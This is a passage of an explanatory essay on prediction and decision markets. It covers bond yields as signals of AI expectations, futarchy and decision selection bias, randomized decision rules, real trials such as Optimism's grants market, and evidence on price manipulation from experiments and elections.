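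The 31% assumes investors are certain. If they think money has a probability p of being worthless by the time a bond pays out in T years, the bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yield (the buyer's annual return) rises by about −ln(1 − p) / T. For a 30-year bond, a 20% chance adds 0.7 percentage points and a 50% chance adds 2.3. Budget deficits or central-bank policy can plausibly move yields by similar amounts.

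Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They caution that these periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there seem to be. In an earlier forum post, they noted that real rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low and argued that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

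Rates have since risen. In August, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that 30-year real yields in the United States were around 3%, close to an 18-year high. But investors mostly attributed the rise to heavy borrowing. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds since January, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of national income. The companies are borrowing because they expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker belief than expecting it to transform or end the world.

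Studies of AI news point the other way. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examine why estimates of the normal real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in four such estimates during three-day windows around AI releases. The totals were between −0.23 and −0.35 points, but they should have been positive if AI news had caused the rise. News about deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained. Their estimates stop at the end of 2025, before the surge that Robertson describes.

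Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Across all 30 releases, the result is statistically significant for windows of 15 trading days on each side (p = 0.04, after correcting for the number of bonds tested) but not for windows of 30 days (p = 0.13).

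In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance, which is an odd response to faster progress. Economists have proposed other explanations:

- AI could enrich people who own shares and leave everyone else worse off and keen to save. Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, builds a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. An earlier model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives the opposite result, because people save hard to claim a share of future AI wealth and rates rise before any breakthrough.
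- Faster growth could make government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron estimate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue would grow much faster than spending.
- The kind of release may matter. In Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fall around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rise around releases of models that anyone can download.

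The slump in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 didn't settle how expectations about AI affect bond yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that long-term yields barely moved during a sell-off in the first week of November, and concluded that deficits had driven yields up. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell sharply in October as investors moved from AI shares to government bonds, then rose again on fears of higher central-bank rates. Nobody can convert a yield into a probability of transformative AI while economists disagree about whether good AI news should raise or lower yields. Only a rise far larger than deficits could explain would be strong evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

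### Answers that are expensive to find

Extinction would also leave nobody to check the outcome. Many other questions lack an observable answer too. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing markets handle only events whose outcome becomes public with time. It says this leaves out questions such as whether a scientific result replicates, how effective a policy is and how good competing products are, and it proposes settling contracts on such questions using evidence that traders submit.

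Their list includes questions that an ordinary contract could settle if someone paid to check the answer. For example, another laboratory can find out whether a psychology experiment replicates by repeating it. A sponsor who can't afford to repeat 100 experiments could open a market on each, repeat ten chosen at random, and refund the bets on the rest. Traders don't know which ten will count, so they have a reason to price all 100 accurately.

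The incentive to trade is weaker, though. In the earlier example of a subsidized market with b = $1,000, a researcher who moved the price from 50% to 80% expected to make $193. With a one-in-ten chance of settlement, that drops to about $19. Raising b to $10,000 restores the $193 without increasing the sponsor's average loss, because nine markets in ten end in refunds. But the researcher has to put up $9,163 instead of $916, and will usually get it back with no profit.

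Secrets are a different case, because somebody already knows the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government has a hidden weapons program and, if it does, a 10% chance that proof will emerge by the deadline. A contract that pays $1 on public proof is worth 6 cents. It would also be worth 6 cents if the program had a 10% chance of existing and a 60% chance of being exposed if it did, so the price alone doesn't show how likely the program is to exist. A later deadline allows more time for proof to emerge but makes traders wait longer, and it doesn't help if the only witnesses are dead and the papers burnt.

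### Questions that no observation settles

Some questions can't be answered even with more money and time. Two people can agree on every fact about farming and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. Even if one of them is right, whoever settles the market has no way to look up which. A contract could pay if most philosophers in a 2035 survey say eating meat is wrong, but its price would forecast philosophers' opinions, which can change for reasons unrelated to the truth.

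The question of whether an octopus is conscious may well have a true answer, but the evidence is behavior and anatomy, and theories of consciousness disagree about which behavior and anatomy matter. Replacing the question with a measurable test doesn't work as it did for the question about AI and human experts, where experience with similar contracts could help a reader guess how reliable the test is. Nobody knows independently which animals are conscious, so nobody can measure how often a test for consciousness is wrong.

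A claim about what caused a past event compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A trial that compares two groups can show that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%, but not whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. The effects of a decision that is never made can't be observed either.

Most such questions nevertheless contain a factual part that a market could price:

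| Question | What no observation settles | A part that a contract could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | How much animal suffering matters compared with human interests | Whether injured hens will choose feed containing a painkiller in a planned experiment |
| Is the mayor doing a good job? | How to weigh cheaper housing against slower traffic | Average rent and journey times next year |
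| Is an octopus conscious? | Whether any behavior is proof of experience | Whether octopuses will avoid a place where they were hurt, in a planned experiment |
| Did the assassination in Sarajevo cause the First World War? | What would have happened without it | Whether historians will publish a document by 2035 showing an earlier decision to attack |
| Did this drug cure this patient? | How the patient would have done without it | The difference in recovery rates in the next trial |

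How much a market on the factual part of a question helps depends on why people disagree. A market on rents could bring together two council members who disagree about the mayor because they expect different rents, but it won't if they expect the same rents and care about them differently.

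## Markets on the effects of a decision

A council that builds a bridge never finds out what traffic would have been like without it, so no contract can pay out on both possibilities. An exchange can deal with this by opening a conditional market for each option and, after the decision, refunding every trade in the markets for the rejected options.

Suppose a company's board is considering whether to dismiss the chief executive. An exchange lists two contracts, each of which pays the value of one share a year from now. One is cancelled and refunded if the chief executive stays, and the other if the board dismisses the chief executive. Someone who buys the first contract for $74 makes $36 if the dismissal happens and the share ends up at $110. If the contract is cancelled, the buyer loses only the use of the $74 until the refund, so traders in that contract only have to estimate what the share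 will be worth if the dismissal happens.

Hanson showed in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, that ordinary event contracts can produce the same estimate. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the United States moves troops costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it moves troops and war follows costs 6 cents. The implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/30, or 20%. The same calculation for "no troop move" gives the implied chance of war if they don't, for comparison.

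### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could be used to advise decision makers. Under his more radical idea, futarchy, market prices would determine the decision. As the Ethereum Foundation (2014) explains it, citizens would vote on a measure of how well their country is doing, but not on policies. Each proposal would have two markets, one on the measure's value if the proposal passes and one on its value if the proposal fails. The proposal would pass if the first market had the higher price. A charity or a company could use the same method.

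Using markets to choose between policies has strong advantages. Voters know what they want better than they know which policy would achieve it, and a voter who is wrong about the effects of a tariff loses almost nothing, while a trader who is wrong loses money to someone who knows better. Anyone can trade, so a junior official who knows that a project will fail can bet against it without having to persuade a minister. Prices can also be inaccurate and still rank two policies correctly, for example if traders overestimate growth by the same amount in both markets.

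Open Philanthropy (2014) lists some smaller uses that Hanson had in mind. An aid organization could compare forecasts of how much different projects would reduce deaths, water purification being one example. Hanson also wanted markets on the share price of every Fortune 500 company, conditional on whether its chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

### How a helpful dismissal can look harmful

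Markets on whether to dismiss a chief executive can go wrong when the board knows more than traders do. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble, and only the board knows which. Dismissing the chief executive would add $10 to the share price in either case.

| | Sound company | Company in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Share value if the head stays | $100 | $60 |
| Share value if the board dismisses the head | $110 | $70 |
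| Chance that the board dismisses the head | 10% | 80% |

Out of 100 such companies, 45 dismiss the head, of which 40 are in trouble and 5 are sound. Their average share value is (40 × 70 + 5 × 110) / 45, or about $74. The other 55 keep the head, and 45 of them are sound, so their average is (10 × 60 + 45 × 100) / 55, or about $93. Traders who know all the figures in the table will therefore pay $74 in the dismissal market and $93 in the market for keeping the head. A board that followed these prices would keep the head, even though dismissal raises the share value by $10 whether the company is in trouble or sound.

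The traders are right that a shareholder should expect the shares to be worth $74 if news of a dismissal breaks tomorrow. But the board wants to know what the dismissal would cause, which is a rise in the shares' average value from $80 to $90.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. A conditional market estimates P(A|B), the probability of A if you learn that B has happened, but a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if you make B happen.

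*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives a sharper example, in which traders bet on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other. They would also reason that a president who gives that order is probably in a mood to take other risks, and this inference would raise the price even if the no-fly zone were harmless.

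Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people treat the prices as skeptically as observational statistics. That seems right for markets used only for advice.

### What changes if the market decides

Hanson listed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, in his 2002 slides. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, he argues that it arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and after that somebody uses the information to decide. He suggests several ways to prevent this sequence.

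- Let the market decide. If the board has promised to follow the prices, a dismissal no longer says anything about whether the company is in trouble. The contracts then trade at $90 and $80, the correct averages.
- Let the board trade. If the directors bet on what they know, traders learn that the company is in trouble, and prices move to $70 and $60.
- Announce when the board will decide, so that traders don't have to worry that it will act on facts that come out later. On its own, this doesn't correct the prices for the company in the table, because the board already knows more than the traders do.

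Hanson also argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the bias rarely reverses the advice. He draws a case in which it does, then varies the relationship between the company's value if the head stays and its value if the head is dismissed. In most versions, the bias doesn't reverse the advice. But in his diagrams, the decision-maker knows both values exactly and acts on them. The board in the table dismisses the head when the company is in trouble, whether or not dismissal is more useful then, as many boards seem to do.

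Dynomight doubts that putting the market in charge is enough, and gives a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). People bet on each coin landing heads, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B, because if somebody finds out that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win, and if somebody finds out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

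Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran this as a real market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, traders soon pushed B up to 90%. That was a reasonable price. If there is a chance α that the market will flip the wrong coin even after the truth is out, a bet on B is worth

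0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α),

which comes to 90% when α is about 14%.

Dynomight accepts that the prices were correct by the time the market closed, which is when they mattered, but proposed a harder version. Every day, someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market at once, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The market is then equally likely to end before or after the truth comes out. If it ends before, coin B gets flipped and has a 59% chance of heads. If it ends after, B gets flipped only if it always lands heads. Until a 1 or a 2 is drawn, the price of B should be 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, so the market picks the wrong coin whenever it ends early. In this example, that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the market would also choose B over a coin that landed heads 73% of the time.

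One commenter on Dynomight's post defended futarchy by arguing that only losing options are overpriced. In the commenter's example, traders bet on cancer treatments, including amputating the patient's left leg, which is the best treatment if some scans come back a certain way and a terrible idea otherwise. While amputation has no chance of winning, it is worth bidding slightly too much for it, because the bet will probably be refunded. But nobody would want to bid it into first place, because then the bet would count. This argument works when no news can arrive between the bid and the decision. It fails with the daily draw, where B is both overpriced and in first place.

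Hanson accepts that prices in the daily-draw version are badly biased. He proposes opening a new market just before each possible moment of decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. No information can then arrive between the price and the choice. This is a good answer in principle, but it spreads the same few traders across many more markets.

The newsletter calls the coin experiment an artificial case, like drawing electoral districts to make the smaller party win. Traders rarely know exact odds, and decisive facts rarely come out on a schedule. But the bias doesn't depend on exact odds. It arises whenever the decision-maker will know something that traders don't know when they bet, and presidents and boards nearly always do. The dispute is therefore about how much power people are willing to hand over to the market. Hanson's remedies are convincing for an organization that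 commits to following the price at a fixed time, but much less convincing for a government that only consults the price.

### Why honest bets need a random choice

Traders may gain by lying even when market prices determine the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert corrects A's price and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B and the exchange cancels the bet on A. If the expert also pushes B's price down to 69%, the manager hires A and the bet on A stands. With the market maker described earlier and b = $1,000, the expert can expect to make about $22 on that bet. The lie about B costs the expert nothing because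 the exchange cancels the bet on B, but the manager has hired the worse developer.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a manager always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring formula can make honest reporting the best strategy for every expert in a market on the effects of that decision. Chen and colleagues extended this to any decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Two experts may disagree only about an option that will certainly not be chosen. Payments cannot depend on what would have happened under that option, so any formula that rewards one expert for reporting their belief rewards the other equally for making the same report.

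Dynomight's post has a related theorem about contracts that are cancelled when the final price is too low. Suppose two traders both think that a policy has a 50% chance of passing, and that it would work in 80% of the cases where it passes. One thinks it would also have worked in 60% of the cases where it doesn't pass, and the other thinks it would have worked in none of them. The first trader therefore gives the policy a 70% chance of working overall and the second gives it 40%, but both value the contract at 80 cents, and changing the payout formula can't make them value it differently.

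Choosing partly at random solves the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honest trading if every option has some probability of being chosen and the exchange divides each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the manager hires the favorite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. An honest expert's correction to A's price now counts in only one case in ten, but it pays ten times as much, so it is still worth $22 on average. Pushing B down to 69%, which cost nothing before, now loses about $31 on average, whichever developer is the favorite. The proof assumes that experts don't mind risk and don't try to mislead later traders, and it doesn't cover anyone with an outside interest in who gets the job.

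### What randomizing costs

The obvious drawback is that the manager will sometimes deliberately hire the worse developer. Making this rarer makes the payments vary more. With b = $1,000, the most that the sponsor of a yes-or-no market can lose rises from $693 to $6,931 if the option has a 10% chance of being chosen, and to $69,315 if it has a 1% chance. The average payment stays the same, so an organization that makes hundreds of small decisions could tolerate this variation. But traders would also have to put up far more money, as in the markets on randomly repeated experiments. At a 1% chance, a trader who moved a price from 50 to 80 cents would risk about $92,000 instead of $916. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) raises the same objections and proposes using proxy forecasts to avoid choosing at random.

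It is also hard to believe a manager would go through with it. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible behavior" and think decision markets probably need something more believable before anyone can use them in practice.

Hanson has suggested ways to leave fewer decisions to chance. In a 2006 paper, he imagined rolling two dice and flipping a coin to decide the policy only if both show a one. For the company in the table, contracts that count only in that case would trade at the correct values, $90 and $80. But each contract would count in only one of every 72 decisions on average.

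More recently he proposed that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt, since cancelling a change is usually safer than making one at random. He expects this to produce good estimates of what happens without the change. A reader asked whether the contracts would also have to be limited to the random rejections. For the company in the table, they would. If the board randomly reverses 5% of its dismissals, the price in the ordinary "head stays" market falls only from $92.70 to $91.60. A separate contract that counted only after a random reversal would trade at $64.40. The $10 difference between that price and the $74.40 in the dismissal market is the true effect of dismissal. The separate contract would count about 2% of the time.

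### What happened when people tried it

Metaculus, a forecasting site without real-money trading, has asked conditional questions of the form "If policy X happens, what will outcome Y be?" Its former chief technology officer, Dan Schwarz, writes in Asterisk that potential users haven't adopted these forecasts and that serious technical barriers keep forecasters away from such questions.

Manifold's users tried out futarchy in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. Their opponent committed to a move before each round, and the users bet on which of the three moves would lead Manifold to win the match. Manifold played the move with the highest price and cancelled the bets on the other two. It won 4–3. Picking moves at random would have given it an even chance of winning the match, so the result is hardly evidence that futarchy works, a point more or less conceded in the newsletter.

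The most informative trial took place at Optimism, a blockchain network that gives grants to projects built on it. In spring 2025, play-money traders and the network's usual grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The aim was to increase the money users deposit in the projects. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

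The market's five picks and the council's initial top five had two projects in common. Over 84 days, deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Nearly all of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer of all the chosen projects. With only three differing picks on each side, the result is close to a draw.

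The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected the five winners to gain a total of about $239 million, but one commenter put the real gain at about $31 million. Traders expected their favorite, Rocket Pool, to gain $59 million, but its gain stayed at zero, apparently because people had confused deposits in Rocket Pool with deposits of the token it issues. Optimism blames the play money, which gave traders no reason to avoid inflated bets, and suspects that some projects' supporters were trying to win them a grant. A commenter who had voted on the council objected that it was a poor comparison because it had received little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

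The design also had no market on how much each project would grow without a grant, only on how much it would grow with one. Real money wouldn't have fixed this flaw. Suppose one project will gain $50 million with or without the grant, and another will gain $20 million with it and nothing without it. The first would get the grant because its forecast is higher, even though the grant would only help the second.

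Something like this may have happened. The follow-up in Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared the five winners with the other 17 projects, focusing on those just above and below the cutoff. The winners' deposits grew more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for each project's growth before the grants. The comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect. Its 8,514 daily figures come from only 22 projects, and five of the 17 other projects, including the one that finished sixth in the market, had received grants of the same size from the council, which could easily have hidden a real effect.

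Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, followed with real money in July 2025. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) explains that traders had four days to bet on how much money each of four lending services would attract to Uniswap's blockchain within a month. The service with the highest forecast would get a $100,000 grant. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports that traders bet $70,000 and that the winner, Morpho, then averaged about $207 million in deposits over 30 days. It's hard to tell from this whether the market chose well, because the update doesn't compare Morpho with the three losers, and the foundation had also committed $250,000 to a separate campaign to attract deposits to Morpho. It had committed another $250,000 to Butter, the company that ran the markets, which is a lot for allocating one $100,000 grant, although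 a second round was due to allocate $800,000 more.

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, goes further and lets markets govern projects from day to day. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, someone proposes cutting a project's reward payments by 70%. Traders bet on the value of the project's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal passes if the pass price is high enough to meet a 3% threshold. MetaDAO took in $2.51 million in fees in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, which is evidence that people use it but not that it makes good decisions.

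Blockworks notes that Jito and Drift, two well-known projects, set up governance on MetaDAO but kept the option of ordinary voting through pages on another platform. It also reports that MetaDAO's co-founder had underestimated how hard futarchy is to learn. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that such systems can't yet run without human reviewers, because the author of a bad proposal can find ways to push up the pass price.

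## Trading to move the price

Someone who buys pass contracts to get a bad proposal adopted doesn't need those contracts to pay off. Anyone who gains when other people believe a forecast may be willing to lose money distorting it, even if they can't influence the event.

Elections offer the most obvious motives for moving a price. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) points out that a candidate who seems likely to win may find it easier to raise money, keep volunteers working and attract voters who like to back a winner. Moving a price can also be a cheap way to get publicity. In October 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% in three minutes. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) estimates that this cost about $20,000, a tenth of the price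 of a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal, which covered the crash.

Businesses can have similar motives. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, imagine energy companies buying their own shares to raise the price because legislators look to share prices when deciding which technologies to support. A company's rivals might also try to mislead its managers by betting on a new product's sales in its internal market.

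### What a push costs

Some platforms use an automated market maker that follows the constant-product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out in detail. The program holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, and the price of Yes is n / (n + y). When someone spends x dollars on Yes, the program turns the money into x Yes and x No contracts and adds them to its reserves. It then hands over just enough Yes contracts to bring the product of the two reserves back to its old value. The buyer receives

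q = x(n + x + y) / (n + x)

contracts.

When an automated market maker holds 100 Yes and 100 No contracts in reserve, the price of Yes is 50%. Raising it to 55% costs a manipulator $10.55, which buys 20.1 Yes contracts and leaves 90.45 Yes and 110.55 No in reserve. If 50% was the right probability, the manipulator's contracts are worth $10.05 on average. The manipulator may lose the full $10.55, but the expected loss is only 50 cents.

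A trader who knows that 50% is right can push the price back by buying 20.1 No contracts for $9.55. That trader's expected profit is also 50 cents, since it comes from the manipulator. Larger pushes leave a much larger prize:

| Push from 50% to | Manipulator pays | Expected loss, which is also the prize for undoing the push |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $10.55 | $0.50 |
| 60% | $22.47 | $2.06 |
| 70% | $52.75 | $9.11 |

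The profit from correcting a price grows roughly with the square of the error, so traders have a strong reason to undo a big distortion but little reason to undo a small one. Reserves 100 times as large would multiply every figure by 100, but correcting a five-point error would still earn only $50.

### The argument that manipulation corrects itself

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that manipulators make prices more accurate. He counts them as noise traders, people who trade for reasons unrelated to what a contract is worth. Noise traders lose money on average to better-informed traders, so more traders will find it worthwhile to study the question if they expect manipulators.

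*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a trader who wants the price to be close to some target that the other traders don't know. The others know what to expect on average and allow for it, so a predictable bias has no effect on the price. For example, if everyone expects a party to push its candidate up by five points, they will discount the price by five points. Unpredictable pushes still move the price, but they also make information more profitable, and Hanson and Oprea show that this can raise accuracy on average.

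Hanson accepts that a single attempt to move the price can work when other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. His claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and all the information anyone might have. He also says the theory rests on assumptions and is not a guarantee.

The main assumption is that somebody knows the price is wrong, or can find out for less than the profit from correcting it, and has money on the exchange that they are willing to risk. Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations show how much traders' money and willingness to risk it matter. The simulations start with 11 cautious traders, who have 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a market maker who holds 1,000 of each contract. An outsider then pushes the price from 50% to 55%.

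- The 11 traders bring the price only about 40% of the way back.
- With 61 traders, it goes 82% of the way back.
- If all 11 traders agree that 50% is right, it still goes only 52% of the way back, because they won't risk enough money for such a small expected gain.
- If traders adopt the market price as their own belief, it doesn't go back at all.

The common comparison with stock markets is weak reassurance about rich manipulators when a contract has only a dozen traders, because there may be no informed trader with enough money to correct the price. In *How Prediction Markets Handle Liquidity, Noise, and Manipulation*, the blogger aashishreddy argues that manipulating stock markets is nearly impossible, even for investors with trillions of dollars, because informed traders make it expensive and regulators pursue it.

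### Tests in the laboratory and at the racetrack

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the argument in a laboratory market. They gave some traders a bonus that depended on the median price, and found that these traders couldn't make prices less accurate. But everyone knew that manipulators were present, which made it easier to allow for them. Choo and colleagues also note that this type of market combined traders' information only partly even when nobody was manipulating it.

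Choo and colleagues therefore built a market that worked well to begin with. In each round, one of three possible states was true. Four traders learned that one of the false states was false, and four others learned that the other was false, so their combined information identified the true state. After two minutes of trading, four managers who had seen only the transaction prices voted on a policy. In some rounds, two of the traders stood to earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy, while a winning contract paid only 10.

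Without manipulators, prices pointed to the true state in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, the share fell to 75% when everyone knew they were present and to 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance they were. The other traders had limited means to counter the manipulation, since each started with 200 units of cash and five contracts of each kind, and nobody could sell contracts they didn't own.

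The managers then lost more by not following the prices. Each earned 400 units for choosing the right policy, lost 400 for choosing a wrong one, and earned 100 for keeping the status quo. Following the prices, which were right 68% of the time, would have earned them 144 units on average. But they ignored or contradicted the prices so often that they ended up with less than the 100 units they could have had by always keeping the status quo. Even in rounds without manipulators, suspicion alone led them to give up 37% of what they could have gained from the right policy. So someone who wants to stop a decision may only need to make people doubt the price.

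An earlier experiment, reported in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), had an even worse result. According to Choo and colleagues, prices became useless to outside forecasters once manipulators were present, and inexperienced forecasters tended to be misled.

Manipulation seemed to fail at the racetrack. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses, then cancelled them, and compared each horse with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Camerer had concluded in a 1996 working paper that bettors were not fooled, but in the published article he wrote more cautiously that some read information into the bets and others didn't.

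Camerer cancelled his racetrack bets after about 12 minutes, so the test shows only whether other bettors followed them. Cancelling the bets removed their effect on the odds, so nobody had to put up money to reverse it. Most racetrack bets are also placed just before the start, after he had cancelled his.

### A century of election betting

Rhode and Strumpf looked for manipulation in New York's early election markets, where party officials placed bets. In 1916, people bet $158 million (in year-2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, supposedly kept a fund for betting on its own candidates.

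Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations of market manipulation and found 46. Nineteen alleged real attempts to move the odds, and the rest alleged bluffs or sham bets between confederates. After charges that Democrats had manipulated a presidential market, the Democrat's price was up about 12 points within a day, then fell back sharply the next day. When Rhode and Strumpf included races for governor and mayor, prices were still above their earlier range five days after the alleged Democratic manipulation, which suggests that its effects lasted longer in smaller races. But an accusation doesn't prove manipulation, and some of the price changes may have reflected real news.

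A researcher made 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose at random which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. On average, half of their effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within 12.

Iowa ran one market on who would win the most votes and another on each party's share of the vote. When the experimenter traded in only one, the price in the other hardly moved, so traders apparently didn't take the trade for news. The effect of trading in both at once, as an insider might, took about a day to disappear. Rhode and Strumpf caution that all the markets they studied were large and active, with few possible outcomes and traders who held diverse opinions.

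A trader with more money can influence the price for longer. Rothschild and Sethi found that one trader on Intrade supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential race and lost nearly $7 million. On the afternoon of Election Day, there were offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% and to sell more than 35,000 Barack Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. Trading records later showed that the same trader had placed most of these offers.

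Obama's price on Intrade stayed near 70% for hours while it rose on Betfair. One trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the Intrade price there, then withdrew at about 9 p.m., just as polls closed in the last swing state. The Intrade price quickly jumped to the Betfair level.

Other traders could see from Betfair that Intrade's price for Obama was probably too low, but they had trouble acting on it. Filling the orders would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. Obama's price had been 5 to 10 points higher on Betfair for months, but profiting from that gap required deposits on both exchanges, one of them in pounds.

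The trader may have believed Romney would win, although Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair. Rothschild and Sethi think hedging is unlikely because share prices didn't respond to the race as they had in earlier elections. They consider political manipulation more plausible but can't prove it. They also doubt that it influenced the election, because observers had noticed that Intrade's prices differed from those on other markets.

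A bet that moves the price can also be sincere. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump had moved Polymarket's price. The bettor, a French trader known as Théo, said he expected Trump to win and wanted to make money, and he made a large profit. The profit doesn't show his motive, since a manipulator holding the same contracts would have made just as much. Whatever his motive, Crane and Strumpf's comparison suggests that the bets did not leave Polymarket's price far from Kalshi's, although people trading on both may have spread any distortion from one to the other.

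### 817 small pushes

Nobody knows what the prices in these elections would have been without the large bets. To get a comparison, Rasooly and Rozzi ran a randomized experiment in 817 markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market, they bought enough Yes to raise the price by five percentage points, bought enough No to lower it by five, or did nothing, with equal probability. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

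The markets covered subjects such as AI, politics and wars, and had 27 traders each on average. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than ten traders and those where the trade to move the price would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency. At the time, users could not exchange the currency for cash, but they could turn 200 units into a $2 donation to charity, and they competed for places on a leaderboard. Manifold's prices have matched outcomes well overall, and bots that look for pricing errors do much of the trading.

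Right after the bets, average prices in the Yes and No groups were ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been. Much of that gap remained two months later:

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the original gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

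The 60-day gap has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.6 points. It includes some markets that had already resolved, where the price had gone to its final value regardless of the bet. In markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points. Each gap combines an upward and a downward push, so a single bet still shifted the price by about three points on average after 60 days.

Prices recovered more in the 9% of markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could see another forecast. In these markets, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and questions that appear on both sites may differ in other ways. Prices also recovered more in active markets. The gap shrank by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. It shrank by about half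 in markets where someone had traded in the previous 24 hours.

A follow-up experiment suggests that replacing play money with cash doesn't solve the problem. In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in a currency that users could redeem for about a dollar per unit, less a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the prices in 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of about $16. After six days, the gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down had fallen from 8 points to 4.6. The experiment ended early at that point because Manifold decided to close these markets.

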